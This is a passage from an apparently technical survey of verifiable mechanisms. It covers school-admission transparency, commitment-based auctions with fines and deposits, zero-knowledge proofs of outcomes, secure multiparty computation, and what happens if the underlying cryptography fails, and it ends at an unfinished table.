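Students can also learn more from the application process. In *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions*, Hakimov and Raghavan distinguish between a student's doubt about whether the district computed her place correctly and her doubt about whether it used the promised procedure at all. They show that the district can settle the first doubt either by publishing cut-offs or by asking students to apply to one school at a time and telling them the outcome after each round. To settle the second, it has to do both.

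The combination can reveal the swap that cut-offs alone did not. Cara again ranks Ash first, so in the first round Ana applies to Elm, Ben to Oak and Cara to Ash. To swap Ana and Ben, the district has to reject them both, so it must post cut-offs above 80 at Elm and above 70 at Oak. It must also show that Ash is full, because Cara knows she holds the seat there. Ana now sees three full schools with one seat each, but she has no seat and there are only two other students, so she knows that at least one cut-off is false.

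When students submit complete lists and the district publishes only the final cut-offs, the district could have invented any sequence of rejections that led to the result it wanted. If it has to report after every round, it must account for each invented rejection with an applicant, and the students know how many applicants there are.

Hakimov and Raghavan explain how to use these measures with deferred acceptance, immediate acceptance and top trading cycles, and they found strong support for them in a laboratory experiment. But families must respond several times instead of submitting one list, and anyone who misses a round may lose a place that a complete list would have secured.

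## Cryptographic commitments that fix bids before they are revealed

The ascending auction is strategy-proof and credible, but it takes too many rounds for online advertising, where the auction has to finish before a page loads. According to Ferreira and Weinberg's *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, a desire for transparency led major ad exchanges to switch from second-price to first-price auctions. Ferreira and Weinberg show that, for many kinds of bidders, cryptography allows a two-round auction that is optimal, strategy-proof and credible. Akbarpour and Li's trilemma rules out such an auction without cryptography.

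### Sealing a number

A commitment scheme turns a bid and a random number, called the pad, into a third number, the commitment. The bidder sends the commitment first and reveals the bid and the pad later. Anyone can then repeat the calculation and check that it gives the same commitment.

The scheme is hiding if the commitment gives no information about the bid. It is binding if the bidder cannot find a different bid and pad that give the same commitment. It is non-malleable if nobody who sees the commitment can turn it into a commitment to a related bid, such as a slightly higher one.

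In the Pedersen scheme, the commitment to a bid *m* with pad *r* is the remainder when *g*ᵐ*h*ʳ is divided by a large prime, where *g* and *h* are public numbers. In a toy version, the prime is 23, *g* = 2, *h* = 3, and bids and pads run from 0 to 10. Dov bids 5 and draws the pad 4. He calculates 2⁵ × 3⁴ = 2,592, divides by 23, and sends the remainder, 16.

A bid of 10 with pad 2 gives 2¹⁰ × 3² = 9,216, which also leaves a remainder of 16. Every possible bid gives 16 with some pad, so the commitment reveals nothing about the bid, however much computing power the operator has.

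Dov could use the same fact to change his bid to 10 later, but only if he can find the other pad. With numbers this small, he can find it by trial and error. With numbers of realistic size, finding a second bid and pad that give the same commitment would reveal the power to which *g* must be raised to give *h*, and cryptographers believe that nobody can compute this in a reasonable time. Whoever chose *h* may already know the power, so each bidder has to supply her own *h* for the commitments she receives. Otherwise, the operator could change its fake bids. Supplying these values takes one setup round, which can serve any number of auctions.

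The plain Pedersen scheme is malleable. Suppose a rival sees Dov's commitment, 16, and multiplies it by *g*², which is 4. The result, 64, leaves a remainder of 18, which is the commitment to a bid of 7 with pad 4. The rival has now bid two more than Dov without knowing Dov's bid. When Dov reveals 5 and 4, the rival reveals 7 and 4. Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni (2024), in *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast*, point out that an operator could use malleability to place a fake bid just below a real one. Ferreira and Weinberg add digital signatures to the scheme to prevent such copying.

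### Two rounds and a handful of fake bids

The simplest auction with commitments has two rounds. In the first, every bidder sends the operator a commitment, and the operator forwards it to all the other bidders. In the second, every bidder sends her bid and pad, and the operator forwards those too. Everybody can then check the bids against the commitments and work out the second-price result.

The operator can still invent bidders, but it has to commit to their bids before it knows anyone else's. If it also had to reveal every fake bid, the fakes would only raise the reserve price, which is already set at the level that earns the most.

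No one can force a bidder to reveal a bid, so the rules have to cover bids that stay concealed. If the auction stopped, anyone could wreck it by sending a commitment and disappearing, and an honest bidder with a bad connection might do so by accident. If the operator restarted the auction, it would already know some of the bids. The simple auction therefore ignores concealed bids.

This lets the operator cheat. Dov bids 5 and Ella bids 10, so Ella should pay 5. In the first round, the operator also commits to fake bids of 9, 11 and 12. After seeing Ella's 10, it reveals only the 9 and charges her 9. Ella sees only that two bidders failed to reveal. If she had bid 11.50, the operator would have revealed the 11 as well. With enough closely spaced fake bids, it can charge any winner nearly her full bid.

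Ferreira and Weinberg calculate the gain in a smaller case, with a single real bidder whose value is 1 or 2 with equal probability. An honest operator with a reserve of 1 earns 1. A dishonest one commits to a fake bid of 2 and conceals it if the real bidder bid 1. It earns 2 half the time and 1 the other half, or 1.50 on average.

### A fine for every concealed bid

Their repair is to make concealment expensive. The deferred revelation auction works as follows when all bidders' values come from the same distribution:

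1. Each bidder chooses a bid and a random pad, and sends the operator the commitment and a deposit.
2. The operator forwards every commitment to all the other bidders.
3. Each bidder sends her bid and pad, and the operator forwards these to all the others.
4. A bid counts only if it matches its commitment. The highest bid that counts wins if it beats the reserve, and the winner pays the reserve or the next-highest bid that counts, whichever is higher.
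5. Every bidder who failed to reveal pays a fixed fine to the winner.

Ella can check the last step herself by counting the commitments she received and the bids the operator revealed. There should be one fine for each commitment without a revealed bid. The fines have to go to someone other than the operator, because otherwise an operator that invented a bidder would pay the fine to itself.

In the small case, a fine of 1 is enough to remove the gain from a fake bid. Suppose the real bidder has bid 1 and the operator has entered a fake bid of 2. The operator can conceal the fake bid, collect 1 from the bidder and pay the fine of 1, or it can reveal the fake bid and sell nothing. It earns zero either way, so its average revenue is 1, the same as if it had been honest.

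For the larger example, suppose values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 4, so the chance of a value above *v* is *e*^(−*v*/4). The virtual value is *v* − 4, which makes the best reserve 4. Let the fine also be 4. The operator that committed to 9, 11 and 12 collects 9 from Ella and pays her two fines totaling 8, so it earns 1 instead of the 5 it would have earned by following the rules.

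If the operator had committed only to the fake bid of 9, it would have collected 9 and paid nothing. But it has to choose its fake bids without knowing the real ones. If Ella's value were 8, the fake 9 would beat her, and the operator could either reveal it and sell nothing, or conceal it, collect 5 and pay 4. So the operator is betting that each fake bid will land between the two highest real bids.

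Ferreira and Weinberg prove that a fine equal to the best reserve price makes this gamble unprofitable if the distribution of values has a monotone hazard rate. The hazard rate at *v* is the rate at which bidders still willing to pay *v* drop out as the price rises past *v*. It is monotone if it never falls as the price rises. It rises for values spread evenly over a range and is constant for the exponential distribution.

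The proof uses a theorem of Roger Myerson's, which says that the average revenue of any strategy-proof auction equals the average virtual value of the winner. The honest auction sells to the bidder with the highest virtual value whenever that is positive, so nothing can beat it on this measure. Now take a dishonest operator and consider a winner with value *v*:

- If *v* is above every bid the operator sent her, she wins and pays at most the highest of them. The operator fixed those bids without knowing hers, so it is running a strategy-proof auction with a different reserve, and it earns at most her virtual value on average.
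- If *v* is below one of the fake bids, the operator has to conceal at least one to sell to her. It collects at most *v* and pays at least the reserve *r*, so it keeps at most *v* − *r*. The virtual value is zero at *r*, and a monotone hazard rate means that it rises at least as fast as *v*. So *v* − *r* is again no more than her virtual value.

A smaller fine would not be enough. Ganesh and Zhang (2025) prove this in *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments*, using one bidder whose value is drawn from an exponential distribution. Suppose the mean is 4 and the operator commits to a fake bid of 5, which it conceals if the bidder's value is between 4 and 5. The operator collects an extra 1 when her value is above 5 (probability 0.287) and pays the fine when her value is between 4 and 5 (probability 0.081). On average, it gains 0.04 with a fine of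 3 and loses 0.04 with a fine of 4.

The deferred revelation auction is strategy-proof in a slightly weaker sense than a plain second-price auction, because honest bidding is best only if the other bidders also follow their instructions. In theory, Dov could commit to an enormous bid and plan to conceal it only if he receives the exact commitment that a bid of 5 with pad 12 produces. Ella would then do best to send that commitment. Dov has no obvious reason to do this, however.

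Fines do not deter an operator that wants Dov to win. The operator can commit to a fake bid far above anything Ella might offer, reveal that bid to her, and sell to Dov without paying a fine, because it has not concealed any bid.

### Why heavy tails defeat the fine

Distributions with a monotone hazard rate have few very high values. Under the exponential distribution with a mean of 4, about one in 70 billion bidders willing to pay 100 would also pay 200. Prices for art or internet names may not follow this pattern.

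The broader class of *α*-strongly regular distributions allows heavier tails. In these distributions, the virtual value rises by at least *α* whenever the value rises by 1. With *α* = 1 this is the monotone hazard rate condition, and with *α* = 0 it is ordinary regularity, which requires only that the virtual value never falls. For example, if the chance of a value above *v* is 1/*v*² for *v* of at least 1, *α* is 1/2, and a quarter of the bidders who would pay 100 would also pay 200. If the chance is 1/*v*, *α* is 0, and half of the bidders who would pay 100 would also pay 200.

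For *α* between 0 and 1, the two-round auction is nearly credible. If values have no upper limit, Ferreira and Weinberg's formula gives a fine that keeps the gain from cheating below any chosen percentage, however small. But the fine can be huge. With the 1/*v*² distribution, ten bidders and a limit of 1%, it is 160,000 times the reserve price. A fine of this size is enough for the proof, but a lower one might also work.

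No fine removes the gain completely when there are at least two bidders, because the operator talks to them separately. Suppose the fine is 10 and values follow the 1/*v*² distribution. The operator collects both commitments and tells Dov that the first round is over. Dov reveals an unusually high bid of 40. The operator hasn't yet closed the first round for Ella, so it sends her one more commitment, to a fake bid of 50.

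If Ella's value is below 40, Dov wins and the operator loses nothing. If it is above 50, the operator reveals the fake and charges her 50 instead of 40. If it is in between, the operator conceals the fake, charges her 40 and pays her the fine of 10. If Ella's value is above 40, the chance that it is also above 50 is (40/50)², or 64%. The operator then has a 64% chance of gaining 10 and a 36% chance of losing 10. A higher fine would only make the operator wait for a higher bid from Dov.

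The same trick fails under an exponential distribution. Suppose the mean and the fine are both 4. If Ella's value exceeds Dov's bid, the chance that it does so by at least 4 is 37%, however high his bid is.

With the 1/*v* distribution, cheating is profitable even against a single bidder. An honest operator earns 1 on average at any price of 1 or more, because doubling the price halves the chance of a sale. Suppose the fine is 100, and the operator commits to fake bids of 900, 8,100 and 72,900. After seeing the real bid, the operator reveals the fake bids below it and conceals those above it. If the real bid is below 900, the operator instead reveals all three fakes and sells nothing.

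Each fake bid works almost like a separate reserve price that earns about 1 on its own. The three together bring in 2.78 on average. The operator pays fines in fewer than one auction in 900, so they cost it only 0.21 on average, and it earns about two and a half times the honest revenue. Adding more fake bids would increase its earnings without limit, and the operator could offset any higher fine by spacing the fake bids further apart.

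If everyone knows the highest possible value, a fine just above it is always enough to deter concealing a bid, because the fine exceeds what any sale can bring in. But real bidders have limited money, and few would leave a deposit larger than the most anyone could pay.

### Announcing every commitment in public

The trick with Dov's bid of 40 works only because Ella can't see what Dov has received, or when. An operator with private channels can also hide some bidders from others. Chitra and colleagues prevent both by having everyone post messages where all participants see them at once, such as in an auction room or on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single party can edit or block. The operator closes the first round for everybody with one public message. It can still enter fake bids and conceal them, but it has to choose them all before anyone reveals a bid.

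They prove that the two-round auction is then fully credible for every *α* above 0, with much smaller deposits. For ten bidders with the 1/*v*² distribution, the formula in their proof gives a deposit of 80 times the reserve, and a tighter condition from Ganesh and Zhang lowers this to about 78. That is far below 160,000, but still a large deposit to leave with a stranger.

Public posting does not help with the 1/*v* distribution. With only one real bidder, the operator has no other real bidders to separate her from, so it can place the same three fake bids in public.

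### Raising the deposit with the price

A fixed fine fails when bidders' values are heavy-tailed, because the operator can place a fake bid of 72,900 for the same deposit as a fake bid of 5. In *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions*, Essaidi, Ferreira and Weinberg (2022) let the deposit grow with the bid and combine the two-round design with an ascending auction.

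All bidders first commit to their bids and deposit the reserve price. The operator then raises the price in large steps, for instance by doubling it. At each step, a bidder whose committed bid is high enough stays in and increases her deposit, and the others stop. When at most one bidder remains, all bidders, including those who stopped early, reveal their bids. The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid or the reserve. Anyone who conceals her bid, or who stayed in or stopped when her bid required the opposite, loses her deposit to the winner.

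With a reserve of 4, Dov and Ella each deposit 4, then raise their deposits to 8. Dov stops there because his bid of 5 is below 8, while Ella raises her deposit to 16. Both then reveal their bids, and Ella pays 5.

Suppose instead that Dov is absent and the operator has entered a fake bid of 9, which it must deposit 16 to keep in the auction. If Ella's bid turns out to be 8.50, the operator can sell to her only by concealing the fake bid, which costs 16 for a sale worth at most 8.50. It could have withdrawn the fake bid more cheaply one step earlier, but it didn't yet know whether Ella would go above 8.

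The auction is credible whenever all bidders' values come from the same distribution and that distribution has a finite best reserve price. It needs no public channel. If the price doubles at each step, an honest bidder never deposits more than about twice her value, and smaller steps bring that limit closer to her value.

Large steps also save time. With 1,000 bidders and the 1/*v* distribution, an ascending auction that raises the price by 1 each round needs on the order of 1,000 rounds, while one that doubles the price needs about ten. Essaidi and colleagues show that the operator can keep the average number of rounds constant for any number of bidders by choosing a step that suits the distribution. The number of rounds has no fixed maximum, though, which could matter for an auction that has to end in milliseconds.

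| Distribution of values | Example: chance of a value above *v* | Two rounds, private channels | Two rounds, public posting | Rising deposits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone hazard rate | *e*^(−*v*/4) | credible, fine equal to the reserve | credible, same fine | credible |
| *α*-strongly regular, *α* between 0 and 1 | 1/*v*² | nearly credible, very large fine | credible, large fine | credible |
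| Regular only | 1/*v* | can fail with any fine | can fail with any fine | credible |

### Several things for sale

Ganesh and Zhang extend the public version to sales with several winners. They assume that the groups of bidders who can win together form a matroid, which means that any subset of a permitted group is also permitted, and that if one permitted group is larger than another, some member of the larger group can join the smaller one. The permitted groups form a matroid when ten identical items are sold to bidders who want one each, and they still do if at most three items may go to each region.

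In a matroid, concealing a fake bid never takes an item away from a real bidder who would have won anyway. To sell to more real bidders, the operator must conceal at least one fake bid for each extra sale, and it pays a fine for each bid it conceals. The argument for a single object then applies to each bidder separately, and with a monotone hazard rate, a fine equal to the largest reserve price is still enough. The proof also covers an operator that has ten items but announces eleven, planning for a fake bidder to win the extra one.

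With private channels, that fine can be too small. The operator could tell each of two bidders about the same two fake rivals and not about each other. It could then conceal the lower fake bid and sell to both bidders for a single fine. A fine equal to the largest reserve times the number of items prevents this. The operator must also be able to prove that it destroyed the money, because otherwise each winner would expect to receive the fine for the same missing bid.

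When the sets of bidders who can win together do not form a matroid, no fine is large enough to deter the operator from inventing bids. Suppose two neighbouring plots are for sale and Ella wants only the first. Values again follow the exponential distribution with a mean of 4, and the reserve and the fine are both 4. The operator invents one bidder who offers 9 for the second plot and another who offers 9 for the two together.

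If the operator reveals both fake bids, they cancel out. Ella and the first fake bidder together beat the second as long as she bids more than 4, so she pays 4, as she would in an honest auction. But she bid 10, so the operator conceals the first fake bidder's bid for the second plot. Ella must then beat the second fake bidder's 9 alone, so she pays 9, and after the fine the operator keeps 5 instead of 4. If she had bid less than 9, the operator would have revealed both fakes and lost nothing, so the fine does not make the scheme risky. If the fine were higher, the operator would raise both fake bids by the same amount.

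Ganesh and Zhang prove that if every subset of a permitted group is also permitted, any non-matroid sale has this weakness for some distributions with a monotone hazard rate. The weakness can therefore affect many sales in which bidders want packages, such as spectrum licences for neighbouring regions.

### Deposits, lost connections and public bids

Deposits are the most obvious cost. Chitra and colleagues list the need for large collateral as a limitation of their own auction. Zhang, Yeo and colleagues call deposits an unnecessary financial burden and risk for bidders, who also have to send at least two transactions. Their alternative has no separate reveal step. According to *Censorship-Resistant Sealed-Bid Auctions on Blockchains* (2026), its design reduces the deposit burden by letting one locked deposit cover any number of later auctions.

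The fine also falls on honest bidders, because an operator who conceals a fake bid looks the same from outside as a bidder whose connection failed. The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which registers names for blockchain accounts, sold names in 2017 through second-price auctions with commitments. According to a guide by Prepunk, bidders who failed to reveal in time lost their entire deposit. Some deposits from those auctions are still unclaimed, and ENS warns that bidders who have lost the wallet they bid with can't recover their deposits.

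Someone can also stop a bidder from meeting the deadline. In the private version, all messages go through the operator, so Ella may be unable to prove that she revealed on time. A blockchain can give her a public record, but *Sealed-bid Auctions on Blockchain with Timed Commitment Outsourcing* (2024) warns that the computers that add messages to the chain could leave hers out. It proposes timed commitments, which others can open by a long calculation if the bidder does not. No bid can then stay hidden, but Chitra and colleagues object that such schemes rest on stronger cryptographic assumptions and make the auction longer.

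Another way to avoid fines is to have the participants' computers jointly calculate the result from encrypted bids. The usual protocols for this require a majority of participants to be honest. In an online auction, the operator can register thousands of fake bidders, so it may control most of the participants.

At the end of all these auctions, every bidder sees every revealed bid, including the losing ones. Ella needs those bids to check her price. A zero-knowledge proof could let her check it without seeing them, but that would require heavier cryptography. Losing bidders therefore give up the secrecy that auctioneers granted them in several European spectrum sales.

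## Zero-knowledge proofs that an outcome follows the rule

A zero-knowledge proof establishes that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, so an operator can use one to convince Ella that her price is right without showing her the losing bids. A small example illustrates how this works.

### Knowing a number without showing it

*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) builds auction proofs from a protocol that Claus Schnorr published in 1991. The protocol lets you convince someone that you know a secret exponent. In this example, as in the toy commitment scheme, every calculation ends by dividing by 23 and keeping the remainder. The seller publishes 12 and claims to know which power of 3 gives it. The secret exponent is 4, because 3⁴ = 81, which leaves a remainder of 12. Ella could find this by trial and error, but with numbers of realistic size the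 search is supposed to be infeasible.

1. The seller draws a random number between 1 and 11, say 5, and sends 3⁵, which leaves 13.
2. Ella draws a random challenge between 1 and 11, say 3, and sends it.
3. The seller multiplies the challenge by its secret exponent and adds its random number, which gives 3 × 4 + 5 = 17. Powers of 3 repeat after 11 steps, so it subtracts 11 and sends 6.
4. Ella checks that 3⁶ leaves the same remainder as 13 × 12³. Both leave 16.

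If Ella's challenge had been 4, the right answer would have been 10. The difference between the two answers is 4, the secret exponent. Anyone who can answer two different challenges can work out the exponent, so a seller who doesn't know it can prepare a right answer to only one of the 11 possible challenges. With realistic numbers, the chance of guessing the challenge is negligible.

Ella learns nothing about the exponent, because she could have written the whole exchange herself. She could pick the challenge 3 and the answer 6, then divide 3⁶ by 12³ to get the first message, 13. The real exchange convinces her only because the seller had to send 13 before it knew her challenge.

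The seller can also replace Ella's challenge with the output of a hash function, which turns any message into a number that looks random. The proof is then a single message that anyone can check later.

A variant from 1994 lets the seller prove that it knows the exponent for at least one of several numbers, without revealing which. The seller runs one copy of the protocol for each number. Ella sends a single challenge, and the challenges in all the copies must add up to it. The seller can fake all but one of the copies by choosing their challenges in advance. Ella's challenge then fixes the challenge in the remaining copy, which the seller can answer only if it knows the exponent for that copy's number.

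### What the operator proves about an auction

A zero-knowledge proof for an auction shows that the committed bids, under the stated rule, produce the announced winner and price. Suppose Ella commits to a bid of 10, Dov to 5 and a third bidder to 2, and each opens their commitment only to the operator. In a second-price auction without a reserve, the operator must prove that it knows bids matching the three commitments, that Ella's is the highest, and that the second-highest, which sets the price, is 5. It can't prove a false second-highest bid, such as 9. The bid of 2 stays secret from the other bidders.

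To prove a longer calculation, the operator commits to every intermediate digit and proves that each step follows from the earlier ones. This works for any rule that can be written as a program, including a matching rule. In the school example, proving that the district had swapped Ana's and Ben's places under deferred acceptance required all three students to share their lists. If the students had committed to their lists, the district could not prove that the swapped places were correct, and no student would need to see another's list.

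The operator can also give each participant a proof that covers only their own part of the result. Dov would then learn that he had lost, but nothing about the price.

### Keeping the bids from the operator as well

Cryptographers worked on keeping bids secret long before they worked on keeping rules secret. In 1999 Naor, Pinkas and Sumner proposed dividing the auctioneer's job between two parties. One prepares a scrambled program for computing the result, and the other runs it on scrambled bids. Neither learns the bids unless they collude. From 2006, Parkes, Rabin and colleagues instead let the auctioneer learn the bids after bidding closes but required it to publish a proof that the result is correct. They later extended this to auctions in which bidders want packages of items.

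Danish sugar-beet farmers used secure joint computation instead when they traded growing contracts in 2008. Danisco, the company that bought their beets, could have learned from their bids how profitable each farm was. Danisco, the growers' association and a research team therefore ran the auction together.

Such a system splits each bid into shares. To split a bid of 5, Dov's computer draws a random number, say 4, and calculates 5 + 4, 5 + 2 × 4 and 5 + 3 × 4. It divides each result by 11 and sends the remainders, 9, 2 and 6, to the three parties, one each. One share reveals nothing about the bid, because every possible bid fits it with some random number, but any two shares determine the bid. The parties can add up bids by adding their shares, and by exchanging more messages they can also compare totals. This is enough to find the price at which supply equals demand.

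The farmers still had to trust that no two of the three parties would pool their shares and that all three would run the agreed program. Chung and colleagues point out that whoever runs such a computation may have a stake in the result and collude with a buyer or the seller. They also note that when *n* buyers run a general-purpose protocol among themselves, the total computation grows at least with *n*², because each buyer needs a different private result. For 10,000 buyers, that is roughly 100 million operations. The computation in their own design grows only slightly faster than *n*.

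In all this work, everyone knows the rule. Canetti and colleagues wanted to keep the rule itself secret.

### A price that only the seller knows

A seller may have good reason not to announce a price, because the price can reveal the seller's cost. If a buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and the seller's cost is *c*, the best price for the seller is (1 + *c*)/2. A buyer who sees a price of 0.8 can therefore infer a cost of 0.6, which may be a trade secret.

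The traditional solution is to leave the price with someone both sides trust. Canetti and colleagues retell how Goethe tried to find out how much a publisher would pay for one of his poems. He gave his lawyer a secret minimum price and asked the publisher for an offer. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that.

A commitment can replace the lawyer. Suppose prices and values are whole numbers from 0 to 7, and the seller chooses a price of 6, which is 110 in binary. It commits to each digit separately, using a random power of 3 for a 1 and a random power of 2 for a 0. If it picks 3⁴, 3² and 2³, it sends their remainders after division by 23, which are 12, 9 and 8. These numbers don't reveal the digits. For example, 3² and 2⁵ both leave 9, so the 9 could stand for either digit.

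Ella now reports her value. If it is 7, the seller reveals the price and the exponents, and she checks them and pays 6. If it is 4, there is no sale, and the seller has to prove that the price is at least 5, which is 101 in binary. A three-digit binary number is at least 101 exactly when its first digit is 1 and at least one of the other two is 1. The seller therefore proves that it knows an exponent of 3 that gives 12, and an exponent of 3 that gives either 9 or 8. Ella learns only that the price was 5, 6 or 7.

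The same method lets a seller run a second-price auction with a secret reserve. Suppose Ella has bid 10 and Dov 5. If the reserve is 12, the seller proves that the reserve is above 10 and keeps the object. If it is 7, the seller reveals it and Ella pays 7. If it is 3, the seller proves that the reserve is no higher than 5, Ella pays 5, and the reserve stays secret. If both bidders can see the same commitment, the seller can't quote one of them a different reserve after hearing from the other. That trick made first-price auctions with private costs unsafe.

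### When the whole rule is secret

Canetti and colleagues prove that an operator can do the same with any rule. The operator first writes the rule as a program, then publishes a commitment to it and a proof that it has the announced properties. The participants then send their reports, and the operator publishes the result with a proof that the committed rule produces it from those reports.

Their protocol has to be committing. Whatever the operator does, there must be a rule *M*, fixed before anyone reports, such that for all reports *t* and the announced result *x*

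Pr[all checks pass and *x* ≠ *M*(*t*)] ≤ *ε*.

It must also be hiding. Take any two rules that have the announced properties and give the same result for the reports actually made. Suppose a participant runs a program on all the messages to guess which rule the operator used. If the program answers "the first rule" with probability *q*₁ when the operator used the first rule and *q*₂ when the operator used the second, then |*q*₁ − *q*₂| must be at most *ε*.

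Both guarantees hold only against someone with limited computing power. The protocol can make *ε* as small as desired, and honest participants' work grows far more slowly than the computing power the protocol protects them against. A school district could even use the protocol to hide whether it was running serial dictatorship, deferred acceptance or top trading cycles.

Participants then check the result against a rule they have never seen, so they must rely on the announced properties to know whether the rule is acceptable. "Always give the object to Dov for free" is a strategy-proof rule that never makes anyone pay more than her value. An operator that proves only those two properties can commit to this rule and follow it perfectly. To rule this out, Ella would also need a proof that the highest bidder wins. Operators can prove any property that has a reasonably short proof, such as stability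 in a matching or compliance with a precisely stated law. But Canetti and colleagues concede that the method can't show whether a rule respects the spirit of a law.

### Proving that a secret rule is strategy-proof

With a single hidden price, honesty is always best for Ella because her report can't change the price. Canetti and colleagues also give an example in which the hidden prices determine whether honesty is best. The seller sets one price, *s*₁, for a 50% chance of getting the object, and another, *s*₂, for the other 50%. If half of Ella's reported value is below *s*₁, she gets nothing. If it is at least *s*₁ but below *s*₂, she pays *s*₁ for the 50% chance. Otherwise she pays *s*₁ + *s*₂ and gets the object for certain.

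Suppose that *s*₁ is 4, *s*₂ is 1, and Ella's value is 6. Half of her value is 3, so an honest report gets her nothing. If she claimed a value of 8, she would get the object for 5 and gain 1. The rule is strategy-proof exactly when *s*₁ is no higher than *s*₂, so the seller only has to prove this. The seller proves it digit by digit, using a more general version of the proof about several numbers.

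If Ella buys the object outright, she should learn the total but not the two prices. The seller adds the prices in binary, column by column as on paper, commits to the digits it carries, and proves that each column is added correctly. This applies the general method of proving a calculation to addition.

### Random draws that nobody controls

Many rules involve chance, and an operator could cheat by redrawing until it gets a result it likes. To prevent this, both sides contribute to the draw. Suppose the seller has hidden a price of 6, and Ella, who has reported a value of 7, will pay either 8 or nothing, averaging 6. The seller commits to a random number from 0 to 7, say 3, or 011 in binary. Ella then sends her own, say 6, or 110. They combine the two by writing a 1 wherever the digits differ and a 0 elsewhere, which gives 101, or 5. Ella pays 8 if the result is below the hidden price, as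 it is here, and nothing otherwise.

If either Ella or the seller chose at random, the combined number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 7, so Ella pays in six cases out of eight. The seller proves that the combined number is below the price without revealing the price or its own number, so Ella learns only that she owes 8.

When many participants each contribute a random number, one honest number is enough, provided that nobody can choose theirs after seeing the others. A school district could use this method to prove that it had not rigged a school lottery.

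### What the proofs cost

The proofs about hidden prices need so little computation that a smartwatch could run them, according to Canetti and colleagues. A price between 0 and about four billion has 32 binary digits and takes 32 commitments. Proving that the price is above a given bid takes at most 272 copies of Schnorr's protocol.

*Censorship-Resistant Sealed-Bid Auctions on Blockchains* reports times for two other proofs, measured on a MacBook with an Apple M3 chip and 24 GB of memory. One of them, the "auction proof", took an average of 13 milliseconds to make and 0.9 milliseconds to check. It only ties a bidder's pseudonym to a particular auction and does not establish who won or at what price. The highest valid bid wins, and the computers that run the blockchain apply this rule to bids that the bidders have revealed.

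The second proof shows that a bidder has paid a deposit, without revealing which deposit is hers. Making the proof took 47 milliseconds with 256 registered bidders and 159 milliseconds with 4.3 billion, and checking it still took about 1 millisecond. The time to make the proof rises slowly because the system arranges the deposits in a tree, and doubling their number adds only one step to the proof.

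Both proofs use Groth16, whose proofs are short and quick to check. It needs a one-off setup for each kind of statement. Anyone who keeps the secret numbers from that setup can forge proofs, so bidders have to trust whoever ran it. In the hidden-price example, the two base numbers must also come from a public random draw rather than from the seller.

These times are a poor guide to how long it would take to prove that a large matching follows the rule. In the general method of Canetti and colleagues, the work grows slightly faster than the number of steps the rule takes to run. Comparing two bids takes few steps, assigning 100,000 students takes many, and running a neural network takes even more.

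### Missing bids, invented bidders and leaks

An auction proof covers only the commitments on the operator's list. If the operator leaves out Ella's commitment, it can truthfully prove that Dov made the highest bid on the list and owes only the reserve. Ella can object if the list is public, but she also needs evidence that she sent her commitment on time.

A proof also doesn't show whether a bid is fake. If the operator committed to a bid of 9 under an invented name, it can prove that Ella owes 9. *On SSI-based Private Decentralized Bidding* (Drăgnoiu, Dumitru and Olimid, 2026) proposes requiring bidders to hold credentials signed by recognised authorities. A bidder could then prove that she is eligible and has enough money without revealing anything else about herself. The design assumes that the credential issuers can be trusted and that the party running the sale is honest, since a dishonest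 one could write the eligibility rules to suit itself. It would not stop the operator from asking a real, eligible friend to bid 9.

A proof also can't show that the operator kept the bids to itself. If the operator reads Ella's bid early and tells Dov, he can commit to a slightly higher one, and the proof will still be valid. Bidders can prevent this by opening their commitments only after the list has closed. The operator would still see the bids then and could use them in a later sale, unless several parties compute the result jointly and don't collude.

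Exclusion is a particular problem on a blockchain, where one computer decides what goes into each block of new entries. On Ethereum, a block takes about 12 seconds. During that time, the computer in charge could leave out every rival bid and win with a bid close to zero. *Censorship-Resistant Sealed-Bid Auctions on Blockchains* divides this power between two committees:

1. Each bidder sends a commitment anonymously to a timestamping committee, with the proof that she has paid a deposit.
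2. The members sign the time at which they received it, and the median counts as the official time. If three honest members of a committee of five write 10:00:01, 10:00:02 and 10:00:03, the other two can't move the median outside that range.
3. After the deadline, the bidder reveals her bid to every member of a second committee. Each member lists the highest valid bid it has received.
4. The other computers reject the next block unless it contains the highest bid on any of the lists.

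One honest member of the second committee is therefore enough for the winning bid to be counted. If messages take up to 4 seconds and clocks differ by up to 1 second, an honest bid is guaranteed to count when it is sent at least 5 seconds before the deadline. No bid sent more than 1 second after the deadline will count.

Bidders who don't reveal their bids lose their deposits. A deposit has to cover every bid that a bidder could leave unrevealed before the system shuts her out. If ten auctions can run at once, she could leave up to 29 bids unrevealed, so the deposit must be at least 29 times the intended penalty for each.

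The guarantees require an honest majority on the first committee and a limit on message delays. They also require an anonymous channel that is fast and reliable, which no existing system fully provides.

The design's method of hiding bids also seems to have a gap. The commitment is a hash of the bid message and a number that the bidder posted publicly when she registered. Unless the message contains something random, an observer can hash every plausible bid with every registered number until a result matches the commitment. With 10,000 bidders and 1,000 plausible bids, that takes only ten million attempts.

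### If the mathematics fails

All these proofs rely on problems that cryptographers believe are too hard to solve. The hidden-price example relies on the difficulty of finding exponents. The general construction of Canetti and colleagues can use any of several problems, including RSA, which underlies much internet security, and learning with errors, which involves solving equations that contain small random errors.

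In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical flaws in part of the cryptography that internet security depends on (Anthropic, 2026). According to the statement, the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Johnson (2026) notes that neither the companies nor the government have identified the affected standards or said whether the flaws weaken them or break them completely. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the flaws affect any of the auction proofs described here.

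If an auction's commitments failed, the effect would depend on whether they stopped binding or stopped hiding. The toy example shows a loss of binding. Anyone who discovers that 2⁸ leaves a remainder of 3 can rewrite a power of 3 as a power of 2. With that knowledge, the seller who sent 9 as a commitment to the digit 1, using 3², can open it as a 0, using 2⁵. The seller can therefore wait for Ella's value before choosing the price, and its proofs will still pass every check. It could forge future results this way. It could also forge results and present them as old, unless somebody had kept a dated copy of the original messages.

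However, the hidden prices from earlier sales would stay secret. Each commitment fits both digits equally well, and the proofs don't reveal which exponents the seller knew, so even unlimited computing power would not uncover the prices. In other designs, secrecy depends on a problem being hard to solve. If somebody solves it, anyone who kept the old messages can read them.

| If the hard problem behind it becomes easy | Can future results be forged? | Can old secrets come out? |
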